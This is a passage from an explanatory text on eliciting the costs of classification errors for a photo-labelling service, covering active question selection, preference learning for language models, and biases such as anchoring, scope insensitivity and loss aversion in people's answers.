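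Agreement figures also need careful interpretation. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's ratings of 100 counselling dialogues with those of two experts. The model and the experts agreed on whether a dialogue was harmful in 78 to 87 percent of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison didn't test whether the model could tell severe harm from mild harm. People also find severity hard to judge. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), human raters reached a kappa of 0.60 on whether a response was harmful but only 0.37 on how severe the harm was. Such disagreement among raters limits how closely any model can agree with them.

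### Checking what a model proposes

Human checkers could review the 10,000 errors that a model rates worst, which would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each. They would catch harmless errors that the model has overrated, but they would not see insults that it has underrated.

The designer could also look for severe errors in a random sample of the remaining 989,000 error types. Suppose people check 3,000 of them, which takes about eight hours, and find none that are severe. The designer can then be 95 percent confident that less than 0.1 percent of the remainder are severe, but that could still be nearly 1,000 error types. Lowering that limit to ten would take about 300,000 checks without finding a severe error, or more than 800 hours of work.

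It is more efficient to have people rate every error in the columns where severe errors are likely, regardless of the model's ratings. Rating the 999 errors on photos of people takes less than three hours, and so does rating the 999 errors on photos of medicine. The checkers should give their own ratings before they see the model's, so that comparing the two also shows which kinds of harm the model rates incorrectly.

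## Choosing which question to ask next

A fixed questionnaire wastes many questions. If a respondent has already said that one "gorilla" error is worse than 1,000 "statue" errors, asking whether it is worse than 500 adds nothing. Active querying means choosing each question based on the answers so far. The binary search over classifiers did this for one cost ratio at a time. With a large cost matrix, the designer also has to choose which errors to ask about.

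### The loop

Most versions of active querying follow a loop that Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, set out for medical decisions:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the respondent's possible costs, based for example on what earlier respondents said.
2. Find the decision with the best expected result under that distribution.
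3. Estimate how much the respondent would lose on average if the questions ended now. If the loss is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, score the possible questions, ask the best one, update the distribution and return to step 2.

Chajewska and colleagues tried this on prenatal testing, using a model with 108 outcomes. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, and women weigh these outcomes differently. An earlier study had recorded how 51 pregnant women valued such outcomes. The program learned its starting distribution from four-fifths of these women, then simulated questioning the rest by using their recorded values as answers.

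With a loose stopping rule, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. With a stricter rule, it needed 5.9 to 9.0. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the loose rule and at most 0.015 with the stricter one, but the largest loss under the loose rule was 0.28. The answers came from recorded values, so they were perfectly consistent, which real respondents' answers would not be.

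So few questions were enough because each woman had to decide only which test to have and whether to end the pregnancy. Most of the 108 values could stay vague without affecting either decision. The photo service makes a decision about every photo, so it needs estimates of more error costs, though still far fewer than 999,000.

### Four ways to score a question

The scores measure progress differently. Take the blurred photo from the first section, which the network rates 80 percent gorilla, 15 percent dog and 5 percent person. Suppose every cost is known except c, the cost of calling a person a gorilla, which is equally likely to be 10, 20, 100 or 1,000. The expected cost is 1.90 for "person", 2.80 for "dog" and 0.15 + 0.05c for "gorilla", so "gorilla" is the best label if c is below 35 and "person" is the best if c is above 35.

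The service can ask whether one "gorilla" error is worse than N "statue" errors, which cost 1 each. We assume for now that the respondent always answers correctly.

**Volume removal** measures how much of the distribution an answer is likely to eliminate. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used it to learn how people want a self-driving car to behave, and it found their preferences faster than methods that didn't choose their questions. If P(a) is the probability of answer a, the score is:

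**volume removal = 1 − sum over answers of P(a)²**

With N = 50, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. With N = 15 or N = 300, one answer has a probability of 75 percent and the score falls to 0.375.

**Information gain** measures the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

**information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer**

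Four equally likely costs have an entropy of 2 bits. The question with N = 50 always leaves two possible costs, with an entropy of 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit. With N = 15, there is a 25 percent chance of leaving one cost (0 bits) and a 75 percent chance of leaving three (1.58 bits), so the expected gain is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. The expected gain with N = 300 is also 0.81 bits.

**Expected value of information**, the score that Chajewska and colleagues used, counts only improvements in the decision:

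**value of information = lowest expected cost now − average lowest expected cost after the answer**

The average of the four possible costs is 282.5, so the service would currently choose "person", which has an expected cost of 1.90. If the respondent says "no" to N = 50, only the costs 10 and 20 remain, and "gorilla" becomes the better label with an expected cost of 0.90. After a "yes", the service keeps "person". The expected cost averaged over the two answers is (0.90 + 1.90)/2 = 1.40, so the question is worth 1.90 − 1.40 = 0.50. The question with N = 300 is worth nothing because "person" stays the best label after either answer.

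**Minimax regret** uses the list of possible costs without their probabilities. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, look for questions that reduce the worst possible loss. If E(i) is the expected cost of label i, then:

**minimax regret = smallest over labels i of [largest over possible costs and labels k of E(i) − E(k)]**

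"Gorilla" could be as much as 48.25 worse than "person" (if c is 1,000), while "person" could be at most 1.25 worse than "gorilla" (if c is 10), so the minimax regret is 1.25. Asking about N = 50 reduces it to zero, because the best label is certain after either answer. The table gives all the scores, and those in the last column are for the less helpful answer.

| N | Volume removal | Information gain | Value of information | Minimax regret left |
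|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.375 | 0.81 bits | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.375 | 0.81 bits | 0 | 1.25 |

N = 50 is best on all four scores. But N = 15 and N = 300 are equally good on volume removal and information gain, although only N = 15 could change this photo's label.

The value of information also gives the simplest stopping rule, because it is in the same unit as the costs. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) gives every question a price that covers the respondent's time and effort, and a question is worth asking only if its value exceeds that price. Ten seconds at $15 an hour costs about 4.2 cents. If avoiding a gorilla–dog mix-up is worth 0.1 cents, the question with N = 50 saves 0.05 cents per photo and recovers its price after 84 similar photos. A big service should therefore keep asking questions long after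 one customer making one decision would have stopped.

### Ranking with d·log n comparisons

Active querying can save an enormous number of questions if the items have a simple structure. Sorting the photo service's 999,000 error types takes at least 18.5 million comparisons if they could come in any order. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that for n items described by d features, the number can be on the order of d·log n. Their result needs four assumptions:

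- The analyst already knows every item's position on the d features.
- The respondent ranks items by their distance from a single point in that space. Ranking by a weighted sum of the features is a special case.
- Every answer agrees with that ranking.
- The figure is an average over all the rankings that the positions allow, each equally likely. With two or more features, an unlucky arrangement can require at least n − 1 comparisons.

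Their method adds one item at a time and asks for a comparison only if the earlier answers and the known positions don't already imply the result. When it adds item k, the chance that it needs to ask about any given comparison is on the order of 1/k². The new item has k − 1 possible comparisons, so it needs on the order of 1/k questions on average. The total over n items therefore grows like log n.

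Six features, such as the six kinds of harm used earlier, limit the possible rankings of the 999,000 error types so much that about 224 yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the right one. The method needs some constant multiple of that number. If the comparisons were chosen at random, the respondent would have to judge at least 89 percent of the 499 billion pairs for even a 50 percent chance of determining the whole ranking.

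That contrast exaggerates the advantage for the photo service, which doesn't need a complete ranking. Much of the advantage also comes from the known positions. Once someone has supplied them, the additive model needs fewer answers and produces costs instead of just an order.

Wrong answers make the task harder. If a respondent gives the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated, Jamieson and Nowak's method can still find a ranking that is probably close to the right one, using on the order of d·log² n comparisons. With 999,000 items, the extra logarithm multiplies the number of comparisons by about 14 to 20, depending on its base.

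### Questions that can change a label

For a large matrix, ignoring costs that can't affect any decision saves the most questions. Boutilier and colleagues compared two strategies that show how much this matters. The simpler one always asks about the cost with the widest range of possible values and cuts that range in half. Asking once about each cost is guaranteed to at least halve an upper limit on the regret, but for the photo service that could take 999,000 questions.

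Their other strategy is to ask only about values that affect either the current best choice or the rival that could turn out to beat it by the most. On a car-rental problem with 150 unknown values, this reduced the minimax regret from 18 percent of the best achievable value to under 2 percent in 80 questions. On a house-buying problem, the regret fell from 40 percent to under 5 percent in about 120 questions. Halving the widest range did much worse on the car problem because it led to questions about combinations of features that no available car had. The respondents were simulated and never made mistakes.

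Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, prove that under certain conditions, data collection can stop earlier when it is aimed at the decision than when it is aimed at predicting every cost accurately. Their score does not depend on the overall scale of the predicted costs. Suppose one model predicts costs of 1 and 2 for two options and another predicts 10 and 20. The first option has the lower cost in both predictions, so there is little reason to find out which model is right. If the predictions are instead 1 and 2 against 2 and 1, the numbers are much closer but lead to different choices, so Wan and colleagues would investigate this disagreement rather than the first.

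For the photo service, a simple test shows whether a cost could matter. An uncertain entry C(i,j) can change the choice for photo x only if:

**P(j|x) × (highest plausible cost − lowest plausible cost) ≥ gap**

The gap is the difference in expected cost between the best option and the next best. As before, leaving a photo unlabelled costs 0.5.

If a photo almost certainly shows a jet ski and has a one-in-a-million chance of showing a turtle, even a cost of 1,000 for mislabeling the turtle adds only 0.001 to the expected cost, so asking people about that error wouldn't change the decision. For a photo rated 99 percent gorilla and 1 percent person, the cost of labeling a person a gorilla could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 1,000. That adds between 0.1 and 10 to the expected cost, so whether the service prints the label depends on the answer.

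The designer can run this test on a large sample of photos without asking anyone anything. If the network seriously confuses each label with about 20 others, roughly 20,000 of the 999,000 entries will pass. One respondent could rate all of them in about 56 hours, or the loop could choose which ones to ask about.

Entries that fail the test individually can still matter together. If 500 labels each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and could each cost as much as 10, each adds at most 0.001 to the expected cost. Together they could add 0.5, which equals the cost of leaving the photo unlabelled. So the designer should also check the combined total for the entries that fail.

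### How the worst errors can drop out

The same test can skip the question about a rare but terrible error. Suppose the designer assumes that no error costs more than 100. If a photo is rated 99.9 percent likely to show a gorilla and 0.1 percent likely to show a person, the risk of labelling a person a gorilla adds at most 0.1 to the expected cost. The service therefore prints the label, and the test rules out asking for the error's exact cost. If the true cost is 1,000, the label has an expected cost of 1.0 and the service should have left the photo unlabelled. Among a million such photos, about 1,000 people would be labelled gorillas. The loop can't correct the mistake because it never asks how much the error costs.

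A distribution that allows for extreme costs doesn't always help, because programs often approximate it with random samples. Suppose the cost is probably 10 but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being 10,000, which makes it about 15 on average. For a photo rated 96 percent gorilla and 4 percent person, this gives "gorilla" an expected cost of 0.60, so the service should withhold the label. But 1,000 random samples have a 61 percent chance of missing the extreme value. The program would then calculate an expected cost of 0.40, print the label, and calculate no benefit from asking about the cost.

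Bad probabilities do the same damage, because they can make even a huge cost look negligible.

Boutilier identifies another problem with considering only one question at a time. Suppose the network rates a photo 90 percent sweets, 5 percent medicine and 5 percent batteries, and calling either of the last two "sweets" is equally likely to cost 2 or 20. The expected cost of "sweets" is 1.10, so the service leaves the photo unlabelled at a cost of 0.5. Learning that one of the errors costs only 2 lowers the expected cost to 0.65, which is still above 0.5, so the decision doesn't change. Each question therefore has a value of zero, and the program asks neither. But if both errors cost 2, the expected cost is 0.20, and labelling the photo "sweets" saves 0.30 compared with leaving it unlabelled. There is a 25 percent chance of this, so the two questions together are worth 0.075 per photo.

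Boutilier's solution is to plan whole sequences of questions, so that a question's value includes how useful it makes later ones. Calculating the best sequence exactly is impractical because the possible costs form a continuous range, so his method approximates it.

The photo service can use precautions that take less effort. If the designer allows for error costs of up to 10,000, the test will discard an entry for a photo that probably shows a gorilla only if the network's probability is below about 0.005 percent. The designer can also replace the network's smallest probabilities with measured error rates. It also makes sense to ask about every error on photos of people, whatever its score.

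### The problem of near-ties

The most informative question in theory is often one that people can't answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, the question that eliminates the most possibilities is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Users can't tell these speeds apart, so their answer is close to random.

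Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question whose options are identical. The score is higher when the answer is harder to predict, and the program can't predict a choice between identical options, even though that choice reveals nothing about the person's preferences.

Information gain avoids this if the program has a realistic model of how people make mistakes. The formula can also take this form:

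**information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the costs were known**

The second term measures the respondent's unreliability. Suppose the "gorilla" error has a cost c of either 10 or 1,000, and the respondent calls it worse than N statue errors with probability c/(c + N), as in the Bradley–Terry model with costs as strengths. With N = 100, the respondent answers correctly 91 percent of the time, and the answer provides 0.56 bits of information. Now suppose the service asks whether "gorilla" is a worse label for a person than "chimpanzee", and the two errors are equally bad whatever their cost. The respondent is equally likely to give either answer, so the answer provides no information. Volume removal gives both questions a score of 0.5.

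Bıyık and colleagues tested both scores with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people who watched a real robot. Everyone answered 15 questions chosen with each score. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In separate tests with simulated users, adding an "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers.

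The reply depends on how accurate the model of human error is, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Even with a perfect model, easy questions eventually run out. If the answers have narrowed the cost of the "gorilla" error to either 70 or 140, the best choice of N is about 99, and under the same model the question yields only 0.02 bits. The earlier question yielded about 26 times as much, and both questions take ten seconds to answer.

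Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when even the best question has a negative score. Someone must then decide how much a bit of information is worth. With the value of information, the same difficulty often goes away, because a question that distinguishes 70 from 140 matters only for photos whose label depends on the difference. Chajewska and colleagues also found that the questions their program chose were usually easy. On average, the probability in the question was 0.21 away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent.

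### Active and random selection for language models

The largest tests of active querying now come from training language models on preferences between responses. The results conflict.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Four small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, each wrote several responses to every prompt, and another model judged the pairs that the selection method picked. The active method chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses that the model itself rated furthest apart.

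Active selection did not meaningfully improve how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's, and it took about 20 times as long per round. It did help prevent some failures. When one 2-billion-parameter model trained on randomly chosen pairs about harmlessness, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, whereas its accuracy stayed level with active selection.

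Other studies are more positive about adaptive selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) matched or beat non-adaptive methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. Their new scoring rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and so avoid near-ties. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) got the best results on small budgets with a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs responses with similar records. They used estimated information gain to choose the pairs. *ActiveDPO* (2025) and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also report gains over existing methods.

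Each of these four papers introduces its own method, so it isn't surprising that they report successes. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and a better one might have won. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that many selection methods rely on simplified local approximations of the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good these are.

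Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection did well because almost any pair of a model's own responses is informative. That is much less true of the photo service, where a few severe errors are hidden among hundreds of thousands of trivial ones. The extra computing time needed to choose questions also matters less when people answer them, because their time usually costs more. The null result is still a good reason to include random selection in any trial. If the more complex method does no better on held-back answers, the designer can drop it and choose questions at random.

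### Letting a language model ask the questions

All the scores above are ways to choose from a list of questions written in advance. A language model can instead write its own questions during the conversation. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. They divided the 388 participants among three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

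Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge. Other participants described their preferences in writing, without an interview. For the articles, some groups instead judged existing examples, chosen at random or to cover a variety of subjects.

The interviews led to better predictions than the written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when Li and colleagues also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on every topic, although the groups of 20 to 30 people were too small to confirm this for the moral questions. For articles, asking open-ended questions worked significantly better than having people judge existing examples. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description.

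People also left things out of their descriptions or got them wrong. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Someone listing unacceptable photo labels would probably make similar mistakes, and an interviewer could catch them by suggesting examples.

Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer, without giving it an explicit score for choosing questions. They suggest combining such interviews with the formal methods. In side experiments with simulated users, they found no significant difference between random selection and two active methods for choosing existing examples. The simulated users imitated people well on articles and email addresses but poorly on the moral questions. Simulated respondents may therefore be unreliable for testing methods of eliciting error costs, since the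 worst errors are largely moral matters.

For the photo service, an interviewer would be most useful for finding errors that nobody has thought to list. It could ask a police officer which labels would be insulting on a photo of them and, if the officer said "pig", ask whether other animals would be as bad. But Li and colleagues tested only predictions of yes-or-no answers, which don't show how much worse one error is than another. The service would still need trade-off questions to score the severity of the errors that the interview uncovers.

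## Biases in people's answers

Careless answers are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging many of them removes most of the error. A bias pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, so it remains in the average. If a question makes people exaggerate an error's cost tenfold, asking a million people will produce a precise figure that is ten times too high. Psychologists and economists have found several such biases, mostly by studying gambling, health and the environment, and any of them could change the labels the photo service prints.

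### Choosing and pricing

Suppose a designer asks some respondents which of two errors is worse, and asks others how much they would pay to prevent each one. Both questions should put the errors in the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that with bets they often don't. They had 173 students choose between pairs of bets such as these:

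- **Safe bet:** a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

Both bets win about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had chosen the safe bet in about half of the pairs, but in 83 percent of those cases they priced the long shot higher. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and then pricing the safe bet higher, happened in only 6 percent of cases, so carelessness can't explain the pattern.

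Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more. In an interview after one experiment, a student who had three times chosen a safe bet over a long shot, yet priced the long shot higher, said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices. Playing for real money didn't eliminate such reversals. Fourteen students who played the bets for real, and were reminded of their earlier answers before giving their final ones, still priced the long shot higher in 56 percent of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same behaviour among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

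Some errors resemble bets with a likely small loss, and others resemble bets with an unlikely large one. Labeling someone's dog a rat does a little harm almost every time, while labeling medicine "sweets" is usually harmless but could occasionally put a child in hospital. If people treat errors like bets, respondents who name a price will think mostly about how severe the worst outcome is, while those who choose between the errors will give more weight to how rarely it happens. A cost matrix that used prices for some entries and choices for others would then set the cost of rare disasters too high in the priced entries or too low in the others.

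Asking what people would pay for a bet, rather than what they would sell it for, helps a little. In another of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, this lowered the reversal rate to 51 percent, but the rate of opposite reversals rose to 27 percent. It is safest to use one format for the whole matrix, which at least keeps the entries comparable.

### Insensitivity to quantity

Several methods described earlier rely on numbers of errors, for example by asking how many "statue" errors are as bad as one "gorilla" error. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, give reason to doubt that people take such numbers into account. They asked about 1,200 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls how much their households would pay each year, through higher prices, to put nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were dying. A third read that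 this would save 2,000 birds, a third 20,000 and a third 200,000.

| Birds saved | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

A common explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil, almost regardless of the number of birds, and name an amount based on how that picture makes them feel.

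Exxon commissioned this research after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected damage claims based on surveys of this kind. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes that the company put no pressure on them. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to critics of the method, disputes that answers are typically this insensitive to the size of the harm. The evidence is still mixed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes, and their main analysis was inconclusive about whether size mattered.

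Some of the disagreement is about statistical significance, but the size of the effect matters more for a cost matrix. Desvousges and colleagues calculate that a sample two to three times as large might have produced a significant difference between the largest number of birds and the others. But in the model behind that calculation, saving 100 times as many birds raised the average payment by only a fifth, from $59 to $71.

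If people valued photo errors this way, the cost per error would depend on the quantity the designer chose to ask about. Dividing what people would pay to prevent 2,000 "statue" errors by 2,000 would give a cost per error about 90 times higher than doing the same with 200,000. One safeguard is to ask each respondent about several quantities. If someone would pay almost the same to prevent 10 errors as to prevent 1,000, the designer shouldn't divide either amount by the number of errors.

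### Anchoring

Anchoring happens when people start from a number suggested by the question and don't adjust far enough from it. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy various products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

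The starting number in a search for a cost ratio can anchor the answer. Suppose the photo service first asks whether one "gorilla" error is worse than two "statue" errors, then doubles the number until the respondent says no. Someone who would have answered 100 may stop at about 30, because that already seems far from 2. If the service starts at 16,384 and works down, the same person may stop at about 1,000. Surveys that raise or lower an offer in steps have had this problem. Boyle, reviewing the field in his foreword to the bird study, says the problem had begun to discredit the format by the time of the Exxon Valdez spill. He cites a study of river water quality in which this format, with offers starting at $125, produced higher values than two other formats did.

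Giving each respondent a random starting point shows how strong the effect is, but it does not establish the right answer, because the average still depends on which starting points the designer included. Another option is to ask each person about only one amount, as Desvousges and colleagues did in a companion survey on oil spills, with amounts from $10 to $1,000. Earlier offers then cannot influence later answers, but each respondent provides much less information. Boyle also describes the familiar problem that many people in these surveys say yes however high the amount, so the estimated average depends heavily on the highest amounts.

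### Gambles exaggerate the worst outcome

The standard gamble compares a certain outcome with a lottery. The usual calculation for it assumes that people treat a 1 percent chance as exactly 1 percent and weigh gains and losses equally. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory drops both assumptions. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than equally large gains (loss aversion). They also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little (probability weighting).

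In a standard gamble, people tend to treat the certain outcome as the reference point. Suppose respondents choose between the label "statue" for certain and a lottery that gives "gorilla" with probability q and the correct label otherwise. The correct label is then a gain, and "gorilla" is a loss. Loss aversion makes the loss feel worse, and probability weighting makes it seem more likely. Respondents therefore accept only a very small q, which the usual calculation converts into an enormous cost for the "gorilla" error.

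Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed correcting the answers instead of trying to change how people respond. Let c be the cost of the certain outcome and C the cost of the worst one, with the best outcome costing nothing. When the respondent is indifferent, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

**w⁺(1 − q)·c = λ·w⁻(q)·(C − c)**

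The functions w⁺ and w⁻ turn the stated probabilities of gains and losses into the weights that people give them, and λ is the strength of loss aversion. Rearranging gives the cost ratio:

**C/c = 1 + w⁺(1 − q) / (λ·w⁻(q))**

Without the biases, λ is 1 and each weight equals the probability, so the ratio is simply 1/q. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 and used this formula for the weights:

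**w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)**

They put γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of 4 percent, and a 99 percent chance of a gain gets 91 percent. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues fitted the same model to students' choices about health and found milder biases (*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, 2005). The last column below uses one set of their estimates (λ = 2.00, γ = 0.79 for gains and 0.80 for losses).

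| Largest acceptable chance of the worst outcome | Usual cost ratio | Corrected, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates | Corrected, students' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 53 | 126 |

The correction is largest for the worst errors, where the two sets of estimates also differ most. At 0.1 percent, the corrected ratio could be 53 or 126, depending on whose biases the designer assumes the respondent shares.

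### One respondent, two cost ratios

Imagine a respondent who thinks that labelling a person "gorilla" is 11 times as bad as labelling them "statue", and whose biases match Tversky and Kahneman's estimates exactly. The service could ask about this in two ways:

- **Counting:** *How many people labelled "statue" would be as bad as one person labelled "gorilla"?* The respondent says 11.
- **Gambling:** *What is the largest chance of "gorilla" you would accept, with the correct label otherwise, to avoid "statue" for certain?* The respondent says 1 percent, and the usual calculation gives a ratio of 100.

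Now the network rates a photo 98 percent gorilla and 2 percent person. As in earlier examples, a "statue" error costs 1 and leaving the photo unlabelled costs 0.5.

| Question format | Cost of calling a person "gorilla" | Expected cost of printing "gorilla" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11 | 0.22 | print "gorilla" |
| Gambling | 100 | 2.00 | leave the photo unlabelled |

If the network is well calibrated, a thousand such photos include about 20 people. All of them get the insulting label if the designer asks the first question and none do if the designer asks the second, even though the respondent's opinion of the insult is the same.

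Correcting the gamble answer brings the ratio back down to 11, so the service prints the label. Designers may be uncomfortable that the correction makes the service less careful about a racist insult, but the respondent in this example does think the insult is only 11 times as bad. A designer who finds that too low disagrees with this person's values, and should ask people with more at stake instead of relying on a bias to raise the number. A real respondent's answer to the counting question may also be wrong, because people who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 may not think carefully about how many "statue" errors they are accepting.

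### How well the corrections work

In 2001, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the standard gamble with a method in which people name the certain outcome they value as much as a given lottery. The two methods gave different values, but the correction removed the difference.

In the 2005 study, which was a harder test, 65 economics students in Spain valued two states of poor health by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. Three methods compared a guaranteed outcome with a lottery, and the other two compared two lotteries. Comparing the methods in pairs, for each health state and each of three lengths of life, gave 60 comparisons, and 44 of them showed a significant difference without any correction. Correcting the answers with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates reduced the number only to 33. Estimates that the researchers fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15, but this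 is a generous test because they chose those estimates to make the methods agree.

For 24 years in the milder health state, the median answer to the standard gamble implied that death was 3.1 times as bad as the illness, compared with 1.9 times when both options were lotteries. The two methods that used only lotteries also agreed with each other fairly well without correction, so a designer might do better to avoid guaranteed outcomes.

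Researchers can also measure each person's biases instead of borrowing estimates from other people. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, did this for the standard gamble and the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. The two methods gave significantly different values for three health states, and the differences disappeared after correction. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, later applied a similar approach to 150 members of the public. Measuring the biases takes extra questions, but a photo service could ask them once per respondent and use the results to correct all of that person's gamble answers.

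Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, avoid most of the bias caused by distorted probabilities. Their respondents compare two gambles with the same probabilities and adjust one of the outcomes until the gambles seem equally good. Any distortion of the probabilities affects both gambles and cancels out. This works for outcomes that come in amounts, such as money or numbers of mislabelled people, but not for category labels such as "gorilla", which can't be adjusted by small amounts.

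### Weights that depend on the list of harms

Scoring errors on several kinds of harm avoids asking people about gambles over every error, but the weights people give to each kind of harm can also be biased. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) described three objectives with three, four, five or six attributes and asked people to weight the objectives. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was described in more detail. Having people judge whole outcomes reduced the effect somewhat but didn't remove it.

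*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains this as a form of anchoring. People start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes and then adjust too little. In a simple version of that model, with n attributes:

**stated weight = (1 − a)·true weight + a/n**

Here a is the strength of the anchor, from 0 to 1. Suppose a respondent's true weights are 60 percent for injury, 30 for insult and 10 for wasted time, and a is 0.5. The stated weights will be about 47, 32 and 22. If the designer splits insult into "offends the person in the photo" and "offends other viewers", each with a true weight of 15, the respondent will give each a weight of 20. Insult's total rises to 40 and injury falls to 42.5, so the two harms look almost equally important.

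A designer can also use the model to correct people's answers. If similar groups of people see the two lists, the total for insult should differ by a/6, because its starting share is a half on one list and a third on the other. The observed difference of about 8 percentage points gives an a of 0.5, and the designer can then solve for the true weights. The same pull towards equal weights may partly explain why the diabetes patients in the earlier glucose monitor study gave such similar swing weights.

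People can also adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. If the worst financial loss on the scale rises from $100 to $1,000, the weight on financial loss should rise about tenfold relative to the other harms, because moving from worst to best now saves ten times as much. In experiments reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993), people's adjustments averaged 0.34 on an index where 1 is the correct amount.

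In a cost matrix, this would make the cost of every financial loss depend on the range used on the form. If a respondent gives financial loss 10 points on both scales, a $100 loss counts for 10 points on the first scale but only 1 on the second. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compares three ways of asking for weights. People who only rated importance ignored the range, which supports the earlier advice not to ask about importance alone. A designer can also ask about fixed amounts, such as whether someone would accept losing $50 to avoid a mild insult, because these questions don't depend on the ends of the scale.

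### Acts, omissions and refusals to trade

People often judge harm from an act, such as the service printing a wrong label, more severely than equal harm from an omission, such as leaving a photo unlabelled. This may be because they feel more responsible for harm they cause. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but sometimes kills. Any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000 would save lives, but many respondents would accept only a much lower risk.

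Every threshold question for the photo service compares an act, labelling the photo, with an omission, leaving it unlabelled. If a respondent counts harm from acts double, the cost of every wrong label doubles relative to the cost of leaving the photo unlabelled. The ratios between the costs of different wrong labels stay the same, but the service leaves more photos unlabelled.

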